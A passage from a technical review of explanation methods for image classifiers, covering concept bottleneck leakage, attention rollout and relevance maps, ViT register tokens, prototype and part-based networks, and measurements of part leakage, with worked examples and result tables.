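Post-hoc CBMs usually lack such labels, and their scores can be wrong even when they carry no hidden information. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept detector faithful if it predicts the true concepts as well as possible on images from the actual task. They tested post-hoc CBMs on CUB, CIFAR's small photographs and the artificial objects described earlier. On the artificial objects, a detector trained on labels from CLIP had reached 56% concept accuracy, and replacing CLIP with a newer image-text model based on DINOv3 raised that only to 58%.

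Leakage and unfaithfulness can occur separately. On the same objects, a detector trained with true labels made no concept errors, yet the learned head used leaked information, scoring 0.56 on a leakage measure. The oracle head, which applies the true rule, scores zero on that measure by definition, even when the concept scores are wrong.

The problem with machine-made labels extends beyond geometric shapes. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared labels from CLIP, DINOv3 and the object detector Grounding DINO with the human annotations for 50 CUB attributes. The errors of all three were significantly correlated with the backbone's features, so they won't average out during training. Random errors in 40% of the labels showed no such correlation. However, the size of the correlation is a poor guide to how much damage the errors do. On the artificial objects, Grounding DINO's errors had a slightly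 lower average correlation than CLIP's (0.142 against 0.152), but the oracle head did far worse with Grounding DINO's CBM than with CLIP's.

For detectors trained on example pictures from another collection, a more useful warning sign is the estimated distance between that collection and the task's images, which requires no concept labels for the task. A simple classifier is trained to distinguish the features of the example pictures from those of the task's images. If its error rate is ε, the estimated distance is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. The correlation between this distance and the drop in concept accuracy was above 0.9 for the artificial objects and above 0.85 for detectors transferred between CUB and Broden.

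### Scores based on evidence from the wrong place

CLIP compares a text with the whole image, so its score for "beak" can be high because the rest of the photograph looks like a bird. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing groups of images that show a typical part of a class with groups from the same class where the part is not visible and groups from a class that lacks it. The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the group without the part had the higher average score.

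| Images | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Class without the part | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments (MonumAI) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| Birds (CUB) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The scores clearly depend on the class but hardly at all on whether the part is visible. The choice of images may explain some of this, because those without the part were more often close-ups, and Kazmierczak and colleagues suspect that close-ups raise the scores.

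Their correction, CHILI, needs no retraining. In a CLIP model with a ViT, the score for an image I and text T is a sum of contributions:

S(I, T) = Σ A(i, l, h) + ε

Here A(i, l, h) is what attention head h in layer l passes from patch i to the class token, measured along the text vector, and ε is everything else. Each head's contributions form a map over the image. CHILI smooths this map to remove isolated extreme values, because ViTs store information about the whole image in some patches. It then gives the head a weight between 0 and 1 based on how well its maps overlap with outlined concepts in the training images. The corrected score is the weighted sum, so heads that respond mostly to the surroundings count for less.

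The improvement was small. The area under the curve for telling a visible part from a hidden one, where 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet, from 0.550 to 0.587 on monuments and from 0.485 to 0.533 on birds. When the maps were used to outline concepts in ImageNet photographs, the average overlap with the true outlines rose from 46.2% to 47.7%. CHILI gives each attention head the same weight for every concept, even if the head locates beaks well and tails badly. Its maps also show which patch token a contribution came from, but in a ViT that token may contain information from other parts of the image.

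CBMs built on the corrected scores lost less than one point of accuracy on each of the three collections, and only 0.15 points on birds. Kazmierczak and colleagues take the bird result as a sign that the decisions depend mainly on the object. But the corrected bird scores barely distinguish visible parts from hidden ones, so they probably still reflect the class more than the part, which would explain why accuracy hardly changed.

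### Whether leakage can be harmless

Leakage does no harm if people want only the label, and it may improve accuracy, but then they don't need a bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga offers a stronger defence, arguing that concept lists are almost always incomplete, so an accurate model has to get some of its information from elsewhere. With only 22 concepts for CUB, an independently trained CBM reached 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid model with 500 extra unnamed outputs reached 73.3% and recognised the named concepts about as well.

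Ordinary joint training made such hybrids almost unresponsive to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga fixed this with an additional loss, which is the usual class loss calculated after every named concept has its true value:

L_int = L_Y(f(g(x) with true concepts), y)

The unnamed outputs keep their values, so the head learns to combine them with correct concepts. With a large weight on L_int, corrections improved the hybrid's predictions. Interventions can therefore still work despite leakage if the extra information is separate from the values the user changes. In the blackbird example, that information is in the score itself, so a correction erases it. Parisini and colleagues describe a medical example in which a model's tumour-grade score also encodes signs of metastases. If a doctor corrects the grade, the treatment recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

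The defence is weaker for auditing. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the hybrid and the independent CBM. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, almost as many as between two independent CBMs. An auditor would therefore see nearly the same list of concepts for both models, although the hybrid was 26 points more accurate, probably in large part because of its unnamed outputs. Such a list can miss their influence because many small weights can together outweigh the five largest. Successful corrections aren't sufficient evidence either. In another of the experiments, an ordinary network trained with L_int, but without a loss for matching concept labels, also responded well to corrections, even though its concept neurons matched the concepts only moderately, with an area under the curve of 0.81.

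Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that with an incomplete concept list even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But when a head receives only yes-or-no concepts, those concepts completely explain its prediction, even a wrong one, though they can't explain the correct label. Leakage hides part of how the classifier reached its answer, which someone needs to know to check whether it relies on a forbidden cue.

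Transfer to a new task is the least tested of the three uses. A detector that encodes the classes of one task gives a new head information about the wrong classes. The swap study exchanged parts only between models trained on the same task, so its evidence on this is indirect. But even on that task, the scores at λ = 0.01 no longer described shape or colour, so a head for another task could not rely on them for those concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can severely impair interventions when the images change, and does not try to refute the concern that leakage encourages shortcuts, treating shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks.

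## Attention built to serve as the explanation

An ordinary vision transformer's attention map is an unreliable guide to which parts of the image the network used, though people often read it that way. Some designs therefore pass the whole decision through one set of attention weights and show those weights to the user. These weights are certain to affect the output, but a highly weighted patch's representation may still contain information from elsewhere in the image.

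### Why an ordinary attention map is weak evidence

Suppose the class token in the last layer gives 70% of its attention to a patch of reeds and 30% to a red wing. Each patch passes on its value vector multiplied by its attention weight. If the reeds' value vector would add 0.1 to the logit for "red-winged blackbird" at full weight and the wing's would add 2, the reeds contribute 0.07 and the wing 0.6. The attention map would still show the reeds as more than twice as important as the wing.

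The map also omits the rest of the network. A skip connection adds the result of attention to the class token's existing vector, so information from earlier layers can reach the classifier without appearing in the last map. The small network after each attention step can then amplify or cancel parts of the result. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, call it "myopic" to reduce the network's computation to the attention scores. The attention weights are also the same for every class, so they can't show why the network chose one class of blackbird over another.

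### Attention rollout

Attention rollout tries to account for the earlier layers and the skip connections. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, developed it for text models. If W is a layer's attention matrix, averaged over the heads, and V holds the tokens' vectors, a layer with a skip connection computes roughly V + WV = (W + I)V, where I is the identity matrix. Halving the sum makes each row add up to one again:

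A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Rollout multiplies these matrices across the layers to get R = A_L … A₂A₁. The entry in row i and column j estimates how much of token i's final state comes from input patch j.

Take an image with only two tokens, a wing and some reeds, and a network with two layers. The first row and column of each matrix belong to the wing:

| | Attention W | A = 0.5W + 0.5I |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (0.2, 0.8), (0.4, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.4), (0.2, 0.8) |
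| Layer 2 | (0.9, 0.1), (0.3, 0.7) | (0.95, 0.05), (0.15, 0.85) |

In layer 2, the wing token gives 90% of its attention to itself, so the last attention map suggests that it depends almost entirely on the wing. The first row of A₂A₁ is

(0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.2, 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8) = (0.58, 0.42)

By this estimate, 42% of the wing token's final state comes from the reeds, and most of it arrived in layer 1.

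Rollout assumes that tokens mix in proportion to their attention weights. If the reeds' value vector in layer 1 were all zeros, the wing token would receive nothing from the reeds in that layer, but rollout would still report 42%. It also gives the skip connection half the weight in every layer, regardless of the sizes of the skip and attention vectors. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, separate from what the hidden states do.

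Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small model that predicts whether a sentence's missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. The final layer's raw attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, and rollout's was 0.71. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared both methods with input gradients, the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Their results support their advice to interpret the weights with caution.

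### Making the map depend on the class

Chefer and colleagues kept the multiplication through the layers but replaced the attention weights. For a chosen class, their method computes the gradient ∇A of the logit with respect to each attention weight. It also computes a relevance score R for each weight by distributing the logit backwards through the network, including the value vectors and skip connections. Each layer then contributes

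Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and ⁺ sets negative results to zero. A weight counts only if raising it would have raised this particular logit, or if both factors are negative.

One version of the deletion test, run on ImageNet photographs, masks between 10% and 90% of the pixels, most relevant first, and measures the area under the accuracy curve, in percent. A reverse version, also run, masks the least relevant pixels first, so a high area is good.

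| Map for the predicted class | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer's attention | 24.0 | 45.6 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to a ViT | 34.1 | 41.5 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.0 | 54.2 |

Rollout came fairly close, although it ignores the class. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a map that covers it will do well for the predicted class. A class-specific map has a clearer advantage in photographs with two objects, where the new method produced a different map for each and rollout could not. The last layer's attention, corrected with gradients and relevance but not multiplied through the layers, scored 18.0 and 52.4, so most of the improvement over raw attention came from the correction.

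Later methods make similar changes. *GMAR* (2025), for example, uses gradients to weight the attention heads before rollout. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues for plain rollout because it directly reads the matrices that route information to the class token, while a gradient method adds a further approximation. This argument is reasonable, but reading those matrices directly doesn't help much in determining what information the tokens sent.

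### Bright spots in empty background

Attention maps from large ViTs often have a few very bright patches in plain sky or on a bare wall. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced these to tokens whose vectors were about ten times as long as the others. These tokens made up 2.37% of patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, where the network could discard local detail without losing much information.

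To find out what these high-norm tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on one token per image. Classifiers given a high-norm token identified 84.9% of the birds in CUB, compared with 18.6% for those given an ordinary patch token. Classifiers were much worse at predicting a token's position from high-norm tokens, with 22.8% accuracy against 41.7% for ordinary ones. The network had apparently overwritten the uninformative patches and used them to store information about the whole image. A bright spot on the reeds in an attention map may therefore mean that the class token is using information about the bird stored there.

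The remedy was to add a few learned tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and are discarded by the network at the output. Models trained with registers stored the information there, and the long vectors disappeared from the patches. One register was enough to remove the artifacts from the attention maps. With four registers, DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, to fewer than ten neurons in one layer that were consistently very active at those positions. They could move the bright spots anywhere in the image, even into the shape of a heart, by copying these neurons' activity to the chosen patches and setting it to zero everywhere else. Moving the spots to an extra token outside the image required no retraining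 and kept ImageNet accuracy at 71.3%, whereas switching the neurons off reduced performance by about 20%. The network therefore needed the stored information, but it hardly mattered where in the image the heatmap showed it.

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed that registers clean up DINOv2's attention maps, but also found high-norm tokens in some smaller models, such as the base version of OpenCLIP. In DINOv2-L, some patches drew extreme attention even though their vectors had normal norms, so a search for high-norm tokens would miss them.

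Researchers disagree somewhat about what the high-norm tokens store. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms and found mostly textures and background structure. But they used the small DINOv2 model, in whose feature maps Baxevanakis and colleagues had found no high-norm artefacts, so they may mostly have examined ordinary patches.

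### Clean maps can still mislead

Removing the bright spots makes a map look better, but the class token can now take its information from registers that the map doesn't show. With registers, the output of attention for the class token is

Σ over patches aᵢvᵢ + Σ over registers aⱼvⱼ

and a heatmap displays only the weights in the first sum. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, measured how much this matters by letting the last layer of DINOv2 attend to only one kind of token. In the small and base models, the output from patches alone was almost the same as the full output. In the largest model the two were very different, and the output from registers alone was the better match. For one photograph with a clean, sensible-looking attention map, the part of the output that came from the patches had a cosine similarity of −0.009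 with the whole, so it pointed in an unrelated direction.

In large models without registers, the class token can play the same role, because its skip connection carries information from earlier layers past the last attention step. Lappe and Giese recommend building future models without registers and without that skip connection. Until then, anyone who shows an attention map from a large ViT should at least report how much of the output came through the displayed weights.

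### The dispute over whether attention explains

Language researchers had already debated whether attention explains a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) took trained text classifiers and searched, for each text, for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by at most a small amount ε. They often found such weights. They reasoned that if two very different sets of weights lead to the same prediction, neither can be called the explanation. Mondal and Jagtap describe the paper's other main finding, that the learned weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of importance.

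Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search treated the weights as free numbers. In a real network the weights come from learned parameters, and the same parameters must produce them for every text. Jain and Wallace had also searched separately for each text, which makes success easier. In place of this search, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole second network to reproduce the first one's predictions with different attention, by minimising

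(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention)

where λ sets how much the difference in attention counts. Success in this test means more, because it produces a working model with a consistent alternative.

*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that such training yields different attention for text classification but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. A failure to find different attention is hard to interpret, however. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that the second network has to copy the first one's mistakes as well, which pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention.

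Both tests check whether the attention weights are unique, not whether the network used them. The weights can accurately record how the network reached its output even if other weights would have produced the same output. But non-uniqueness matters if it arises because the tokens are all alike. If every token has absorbed the same context, moving attention from one to another barely changes the average, so a map that singles out one token is a poor guide to where the evidence came from. Abnar and Zuidema suspected something like this in their text model, where raw attention was nearly uniform in the higher layers. The same problem could plausibly affect ViTs, but neither side tested image classifiers.

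### Pooling the tiles of a pathology slide

Attention has a more clearly defined role in pathology. A digitised tissue slide can contain billions of pixels, so software cuts it into thousands of tiles, and often the only label is a diagnosis for the whole slide. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, compute a feature vector hₖ for each tile, give the tile a weight, and classify the weighted average z:

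aₖ = exp(wᵀ tanh(Vhₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(wᵀ tanh(Vhⱼ)), z = Σₖ aₖhₖ

The network learns w and V. The user sees the slide with each tile coloured by its weight aₖ and can inspect the brightest tiles under higher magnification.

Since the classifier receives only z, every tile's influence on the prediction passes through these weights. If the encoder processes each tile separately, as in the original design, hₖ depends on tile k alone, so the evidence is local to that tile. The ViT designs do not guarantee this locality, and later models that let tiles exchange information through self-attention before pooling lose it.

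Even in the original design, a weight has no sign. With a linear classifier u, the logit is the sum of aₖ(u · hₖ), plus a constant that is left out here:

| Tile | Weight aₖ | Evidence for cancer, u · hₖ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The logit is 0.6, and tile A is the brightest on the heatmap even though it counts against cancer. A pathologist who assumed the brightest tile showed the suspected tumour would be looking at healthy tissue. When the classifier is linear, displaying aₖ(u · hₖ) for each tile instead would correct this with no drawback.

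A tile's contribution still doesn't predict the effect of removing it, because the softmax rescales the remaining weights to sum to one. Without tile A, the weights of B and C become 0.75 and 0.25, and the logit rises to 3. Subtracting A's contribution of −0.6 would raise it only to 1.2.

### One set of weights for each class

SCOUTER, which Li, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives every class its own attention map. It replaces the final linear layer of a CNN with one learned vector, or slot, per class. Over a few rounds, each slot compares itself with the features at every position and updates itself. The weight of position i for class c is a sigmoid, a number between 0 and 1 that doesn't have to compete with the weights of other positions. If sᵢ is the sum of the features at position i, the class score is

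logit of class c = e Σᵢ a_{c,i} sᵢ

where e is +1 or −1. With e = +1, the weights mark evidence for the class. With e = −1, they mark evidence against it, because the features are non-negative and more attention lowers the score.

This guarantee is stronger than the pathology model's. Since sᵢ is the same for all classes, two classes can differ only in their attention weights, so the difference between their maps, multiplied by sᵢ, accounts for the whole difference between their logits. But the size of the highlighted region doesn't measure the amount of evidence, because SCOUTER's training loss penalizes total attention, and a larger penalty gives smaller regions. A position in a late CNN layer also depends on a large part of the image, so even a tiny region may contain evidence from its surroundings.

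INTR brings the same idea to transformers. Paul, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Interpretable Transformer for Fine-Grained Image Classification and Analysis*, give each class a learned query that searches the patch features through cross-attention, which means that the queries come from the classes and the keys and values from the image. If z_c is the final state of the query for class c, then

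logit of class c = wᵀz_c

with the same vector w for every class. An ordinary classifier has separate weights for each class and can pick out what it needs from a shared summary of the image. INTR can't do this, so each query has to find its own evidence. The user sees the cross-attention weights for a class, one map per head, and different heads may settle on the wing, the beak or the tail.

INTR needs its own transformer decoder on top of the backbone. Prompt-CAM, by Chowdhury, Paul and colleagues (2025), avoids this by adding one learned token, or prompt, per class to a frozen pretrained ViT. The equation is the same as for INTR, with one shared vector w applied to the final state of each prompt, and training changes only the prompts and w. The map is the attention from a class's prompt to the patches in the last layer. To find out which heads matter for a photograph, Prompt-CAM makes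 their attention uniform one after another until the network no longer predicts the class. This is a useful check on the network itself because it changes the attention and measures the effect.

Information about the patches can reach a class's final state only through attention, so the maps are part of both computations. They don't fully explain the logit, because the value vectors determine what each patch contributes and whether it raises or lowers the score. In Prompt-CAM, a prompt may also attend to tokens outside the image, such as the class token or registers, and the maps don't show this attention. Lappe and Giese's results suggest that its share could be considerable on a large DINOv2 backbone.

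Neither design keeps the patch features local. A prompt may put all its weight on the wing token, but if 42% of that token comes from the reeds, as in the rollout example, the decision depends on the reeds too. A class-specific map can therefore prove that the network used the wing token, but not that the information it used came from the wing. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) makes this objection to interpretable ViTs in general.

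### From patches to named concepts

The Concept Transformer combines attention with the idea of a concept bottleneck. Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022), in *Attention-based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, reverse the direction of the cross-attention, so that each patch sends out a query and the keys and values belong to concepts. The weight α_{p,k} is how strongly patch p attends to concept k, and the weights of each patch add up to one. With P patches, the score is

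logit of class c = (1/P) Σₚ Σₖ α_{p,k} m_{k,c}

where m_{k,c} is what the value vector of concept k adds to class c. The value vectors are the same for every image. Everything the classifier learns about a photograph therefore passes through the weights α, and those weights are what the user sees: a map for "red wing", another for "black body", and so on.

For example, a wing patch might have weights of 0.9 for "red wing" and 0.1 for "black body", and a patch from the bird's back might have 0.1 and 0.9. If "red wing" adds 4 to the logit for red-winged blackbird and "black body" adds 1, the patches score 3.7 and 1.3, for an average of 2.5. A patch of sky must also divide its attention between these two concepts if no others are available. It might give 0.5 to each and also score 2.5, although it shows neither a red wing nor a black body. A weight of 0.5 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that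 a concept is half present, though adding a concept for background would help.

Without guidance, the weights also needn't match the concept names. Rigotti and colleagues therefore add a penalty

λ Σₚ Σₖ (α_{p,k} − h_{p,k})²

where h contains the attention that human annotations call for. They claim faithfulness from the architecture and plausibility from this penalty. The first claim holds in a narrow sense, because α fully determines the output. The second depends on λ and on the annotations, as in a jointly trained CBM. The weights are continuous, so they could encode the species in their decimals, just as the leaky "red wing" score did. And the patch that sends out the query "red wing" may have learned about the red from a neighbour.

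### Training a second network to show its attention

IA-ViT tries to improve the attention map through training. As Mondal and Jagtap describe it, Qiang and colleagues split the network into a predictor and an interpreter that share a ViT backbone. The predictor classifies from the class token as usual. The interpreter receives only the patch tokens, combines them with a single attention head, and makes a prediction of its own. The loss has a term for each of three aims:

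L = (error of the predictor) + (difference between the two predictions) + (difference between the two sets of attention weights)

The user sees the interpreter's attention map. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, these maps scored considerably better than post-hoc methods on the insertion and deletion metrics.

IA-ViT's attention map helps produce the interpreter's answer, but the predictor makes the decision. Even if the two always agree, they may rely on different evidence. The third term of the loss makes this less likely, but it compares only attention weights, which omit the value vectors in both parts. Despite its built-in interpreter, IA-ViT is therefore closer to a post-hoc explanation trained together with the network than to INTR. Letting the interpreter make the final decision would make the map part of that decision, though it might reduce accuracy. Even then,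 the interpreter's patch tokens would already have mixed with one another in the shared backbone.

### Faithful ViT and what its guarantee covers

A change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can alter both a ViT's prediction and its attention map. In *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore define a faithful ViT as one that keeps both stable. For every image x′ within a distance R of the original x, the k most highlighted patches in the two images must overlap by at least a share β, and the two predictions must differ by no more than γ. To achieve this, their method adds random noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model (the kind of network that generates images from noise), and passes the result to an ordinary ViT. Averaging over several noisy copies gives the final map.

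The definition doesn't require the map to match what the network used. A method that highlighted the centre of every image would have perfect overlap, and would count as faithful if the predictions were also stable. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, their attempt to reproduce the work, and would rather call the result a robust ViT. They also found a counterexample to one of the original theorems and a gap in the proof of another, and proved revised versions of both.

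Their experiments broadly confirmed the practical benefit. They altered each image with an attack of at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, then compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. The share of correctly assigned pixels was:

| Map | ViT | ViT with denoising | DeiT | DeiT with denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's attention | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
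| Rollout | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Denoising improved the gradient-based map on both networks but made the other two slightly or clearly worse on DeiT, which is a ViT with a different training procedure. This contradicts Hu and colleagues' claim that denoising can be added to any explanation method to improve it. Kurek and colleagues also got lower scores than the original paper on several other measures, possibly because they had only an outdated version of the code.

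Agreement with object outlines measures plausibility, so these results don't show whether the denoised maps are more faithful. They do show that the maps are harder for an attacker to disrupt. However, denoising increased the running time more than tenfold in some cases, and Kurek and colleagues reject the claim that the method is efficient enough for large-scale use.

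## Part-based networks and evidence that leaks between parts

Some networks explain a decision by giving each part of the object its own score. A user might see that a bird's wing added 3 to the logit for red-winged blackbird and its head added 1. This is more specific than an attention map, but it is faithful only if the wing's score comes from the wing itself. In a vision transformer, the score may also depend on information that the wing's tokens have taken in from the rest of the image. Two papers from 2026 measured this part leakage and how much part-based networks rely on it.

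### Scoring regions by their similarity to prototypes

ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*, explains a decision by comparing regions of the photograph with regions of training images. A CNN turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors. The network also learns ten prototypes per class, which are vectors of the same length. If z is the feature vector at one position and p is a prototype, the similarity score is

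g(p) = max over positions of log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)]

where the small constant ε keeps the score finite when z and p are identical. The score rises as the distance shrinks, and only the best-matching position counts. A linear layer then turns the scores into logits.

For one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the prototype for that species' head scored 3.954 and the one for a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. With those weights, these two prototypes alone would give a logit of 3.23 for the clay-colored sparrow class and −0.53 for the Brewer's sparrow class.

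Training needs only class labels. It pulls at least one region of each image towards a prototype of the right class and pushes all regions away from the prototypes of other classes. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training image of the same class, so the user can see a real patch beside the matching region. Finally, it refits the linear layer.

The review *This looks like what?* (2025) gives the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet interpretable: the last layer is linear, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent real parts of the data. These properties do not ensure that two regions with similar features look similar to a person. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that specially crafted noise and even JPEG compression could make the comparison misleading. The properties also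 do not ensure, even in a CNN, that the similarity score comes only from the displayed region, as Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*.

### Prototypes on vision transformers

When Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a ViT as the backbone of ProtoPNet, high similarity scores appeared all over the image, including the background. They attributed this to self-attention, which mixes information between tokens. Their network, *ProtoPFormer*, uses attention rollout to choose 81 of the 196 patches as foreground and drops the rest before the last layer. Another loss makes each prototype's similarity map compact and keeps the maps of prototypes from the same class apart from each other. A separate branch compares the class token with prototypes for the whole object, and the final logit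 is a weighted sum of both branches.

These changes produce tidier heatmaps but come too late to keep the features local, because earlier layers have already mixed the tokens.

Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, split each prototype into up to four pieces, so that it can follow a wing through different poses. Their network, ProtoViT, matches the most similar piece and patch first, then looks for the next match within one patch of the last. Training discards pieces that don't fit with the others. If n of the K pieces remain, the score is

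(K/n) Σ over remaining pieces cos(zᵢ, pₖ)

where zᵢ is the feature vector of the patch matched to piece k. ProtoViT computes this vector by subtracting the class token from the patch token. Since the class token summarises the whole image, every "local" feature depends on the whole image by definition, even before counting what attention has mixed in. Accuracy dropped substantially without the class token.

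Ma and colleagues checked for leakage using the benchmark by Sacha and colleagues, which attacks pixels outside the displayed region. The benchmark's measure of how far the best match moves was 21.7% for ProtoViT and 24.0% for ProtoPNet with a CNN. The similarity scores changed by 2.9% for ProtoViT and 23.7% for ProtoPNet. Ma and colleagues concluded that their network is about as reliable as the CNN versions, and noted that deep CNNs leak too. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't establish that ProtoViT is local. Resistance to one kind of attack also doesn't show how much of a score would remain if the rest of the image were missing.

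### Learning parts without part labels

A ProtoPNet for 200 species has 2,000 prototypes, which is a lot to inspect. Part-discovery networks instead learn a few parts that all classes share, so that the same map should cover the wing of every species. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2024) built one such network, *PDiscoFormer*, on a DINOv2 backbone. It has one learned vector pₖ for each of K parts and one for the background, and assigns the patch with features z to part k with the weight

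aₖ = exp(−‖z − pₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − pⱼ‖²)

Training adds random noise to the exponents. If a patch is at squared distances of 0.5 from the wing's vector, 2.5 from the head's and 3.5 from the background's, its weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network then pools the patches into one vector per part, normalises it, and applies the same linear classifier W to every part:

vₖ = (1/number of patches) Σᵢ aₖ,ᵢ zᵢ, logits = (1/K) Σₖ W norm(vₖ)

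The logit is therefore an average of the parts' scores, and the user sees a map and a score for each part. Training uses class labels plus several losses on the maps, which encourage parts to form a few connected pieces and to follow the bird when the image is shifted or rotated. Accuracy on CUB was about 89% with 4, 8 or 16 parts.

Training also leaves out whole parts at random, so that every part has to help identify the species. This may reward leakage. If a bird's legs look much like those of other species, the easiest way to make the "leg" vector useful is to use any information the leg tokens contain about the rest of the bird.

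### The locality assumption

ProtoPNet and PDiscoFormer score parts differently, but both assume that the features at a part's position mainly describe that part. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) calls this the locality assumption. Nothing in a ViT enforces it. If birds with black beaks usually have black legs, a network can store leg colour in the beak token, and the attention map would still highlight the beak.

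*Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2025) points out that soft masks also cause leakage. They give every location some weight, so a little of the background enters each part's vector even if the tokens are local.

### Predicting a part's attributes from the wrong part

To test the assumption, Aniraj and colleagues divided images into parts with PDiscoFormer and computed an average feature vector for each part. They then trained a linear classifier on each part's vectors to predict the attributes of all the parts. Features from the head should predict the shape of the beak better than features from the wing do. Part specificity measures this advantage. For a body part g, it is

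PS_g = (average mAP from the parts that match g) − (average mAP from the other parts)

where mAP, or mean average precision, measures how well a classifier ranks images with an attribute above images without it, with 1 as a perfect score. The overall figure averages PS_g over the body parts.

A low value doesn't prove leakage, because attributes can be related, as when a bird with a black head also has black wings, which is often the case. Aniraj and colleagues therefore compared two ways of computing the same part's features. In late masking, the network encodes the whole image and then averages the tokens inside the part. In early masking, a part's tokens can attend only to that part in every layer, so no information from outside the part can leak in.

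They tested nine pretrained backbones on CUB and on CelebA's face photographs. Four of the results were:

| Backbone | CUB, late | CUB, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

With late masking on DINOv3, the right part of a bird predicted that part's attributes only 0.019 better than the wrong parts did. On faces, the difference was 0.036. Early masking raised specificity for all seven backbones that allowed it, by a factor of 4 to 15 on faces but only 1.2 to 3.7 on birds. Even without leakage, the wrong part of a bird predicts almost as well as the right one, so CUB is a poor dataset for detecting leakage. The face results are much stronger evidence, since knowing that someone is wearing a hat does little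 to help predict whether they are smiling.

The third dataset, CheXpert, consists of chest X-rays. A finding such as fluid can appear in different places, so it has no fixed part to match. Aniraj and colleagues instead identified the part whose classifier gave the finding the highest logit, then checked whether that part overlapped the region that radiologists had outlined. The most-predictive-part overlap (MPPO) is the share of images with the finding in which the two overlapped. For RAD-DINO, a backbone trained on chest X-rays, MPPO was 0.53 with late masking and 0.62 with early masking.

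The gain varied between findings. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, the overlap rose from 0.40 to 0.90, but all the reported values for this finding are multiples of 0.1, so they may come from as few as ten images. For lung lesions, the overlap fell from 0.43 to 0.36. The measure is also easy to satisfy, because a part counts as a success if it touches the outlined region at even one point, which larger parts do more often.

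### Masking the image before encoding it

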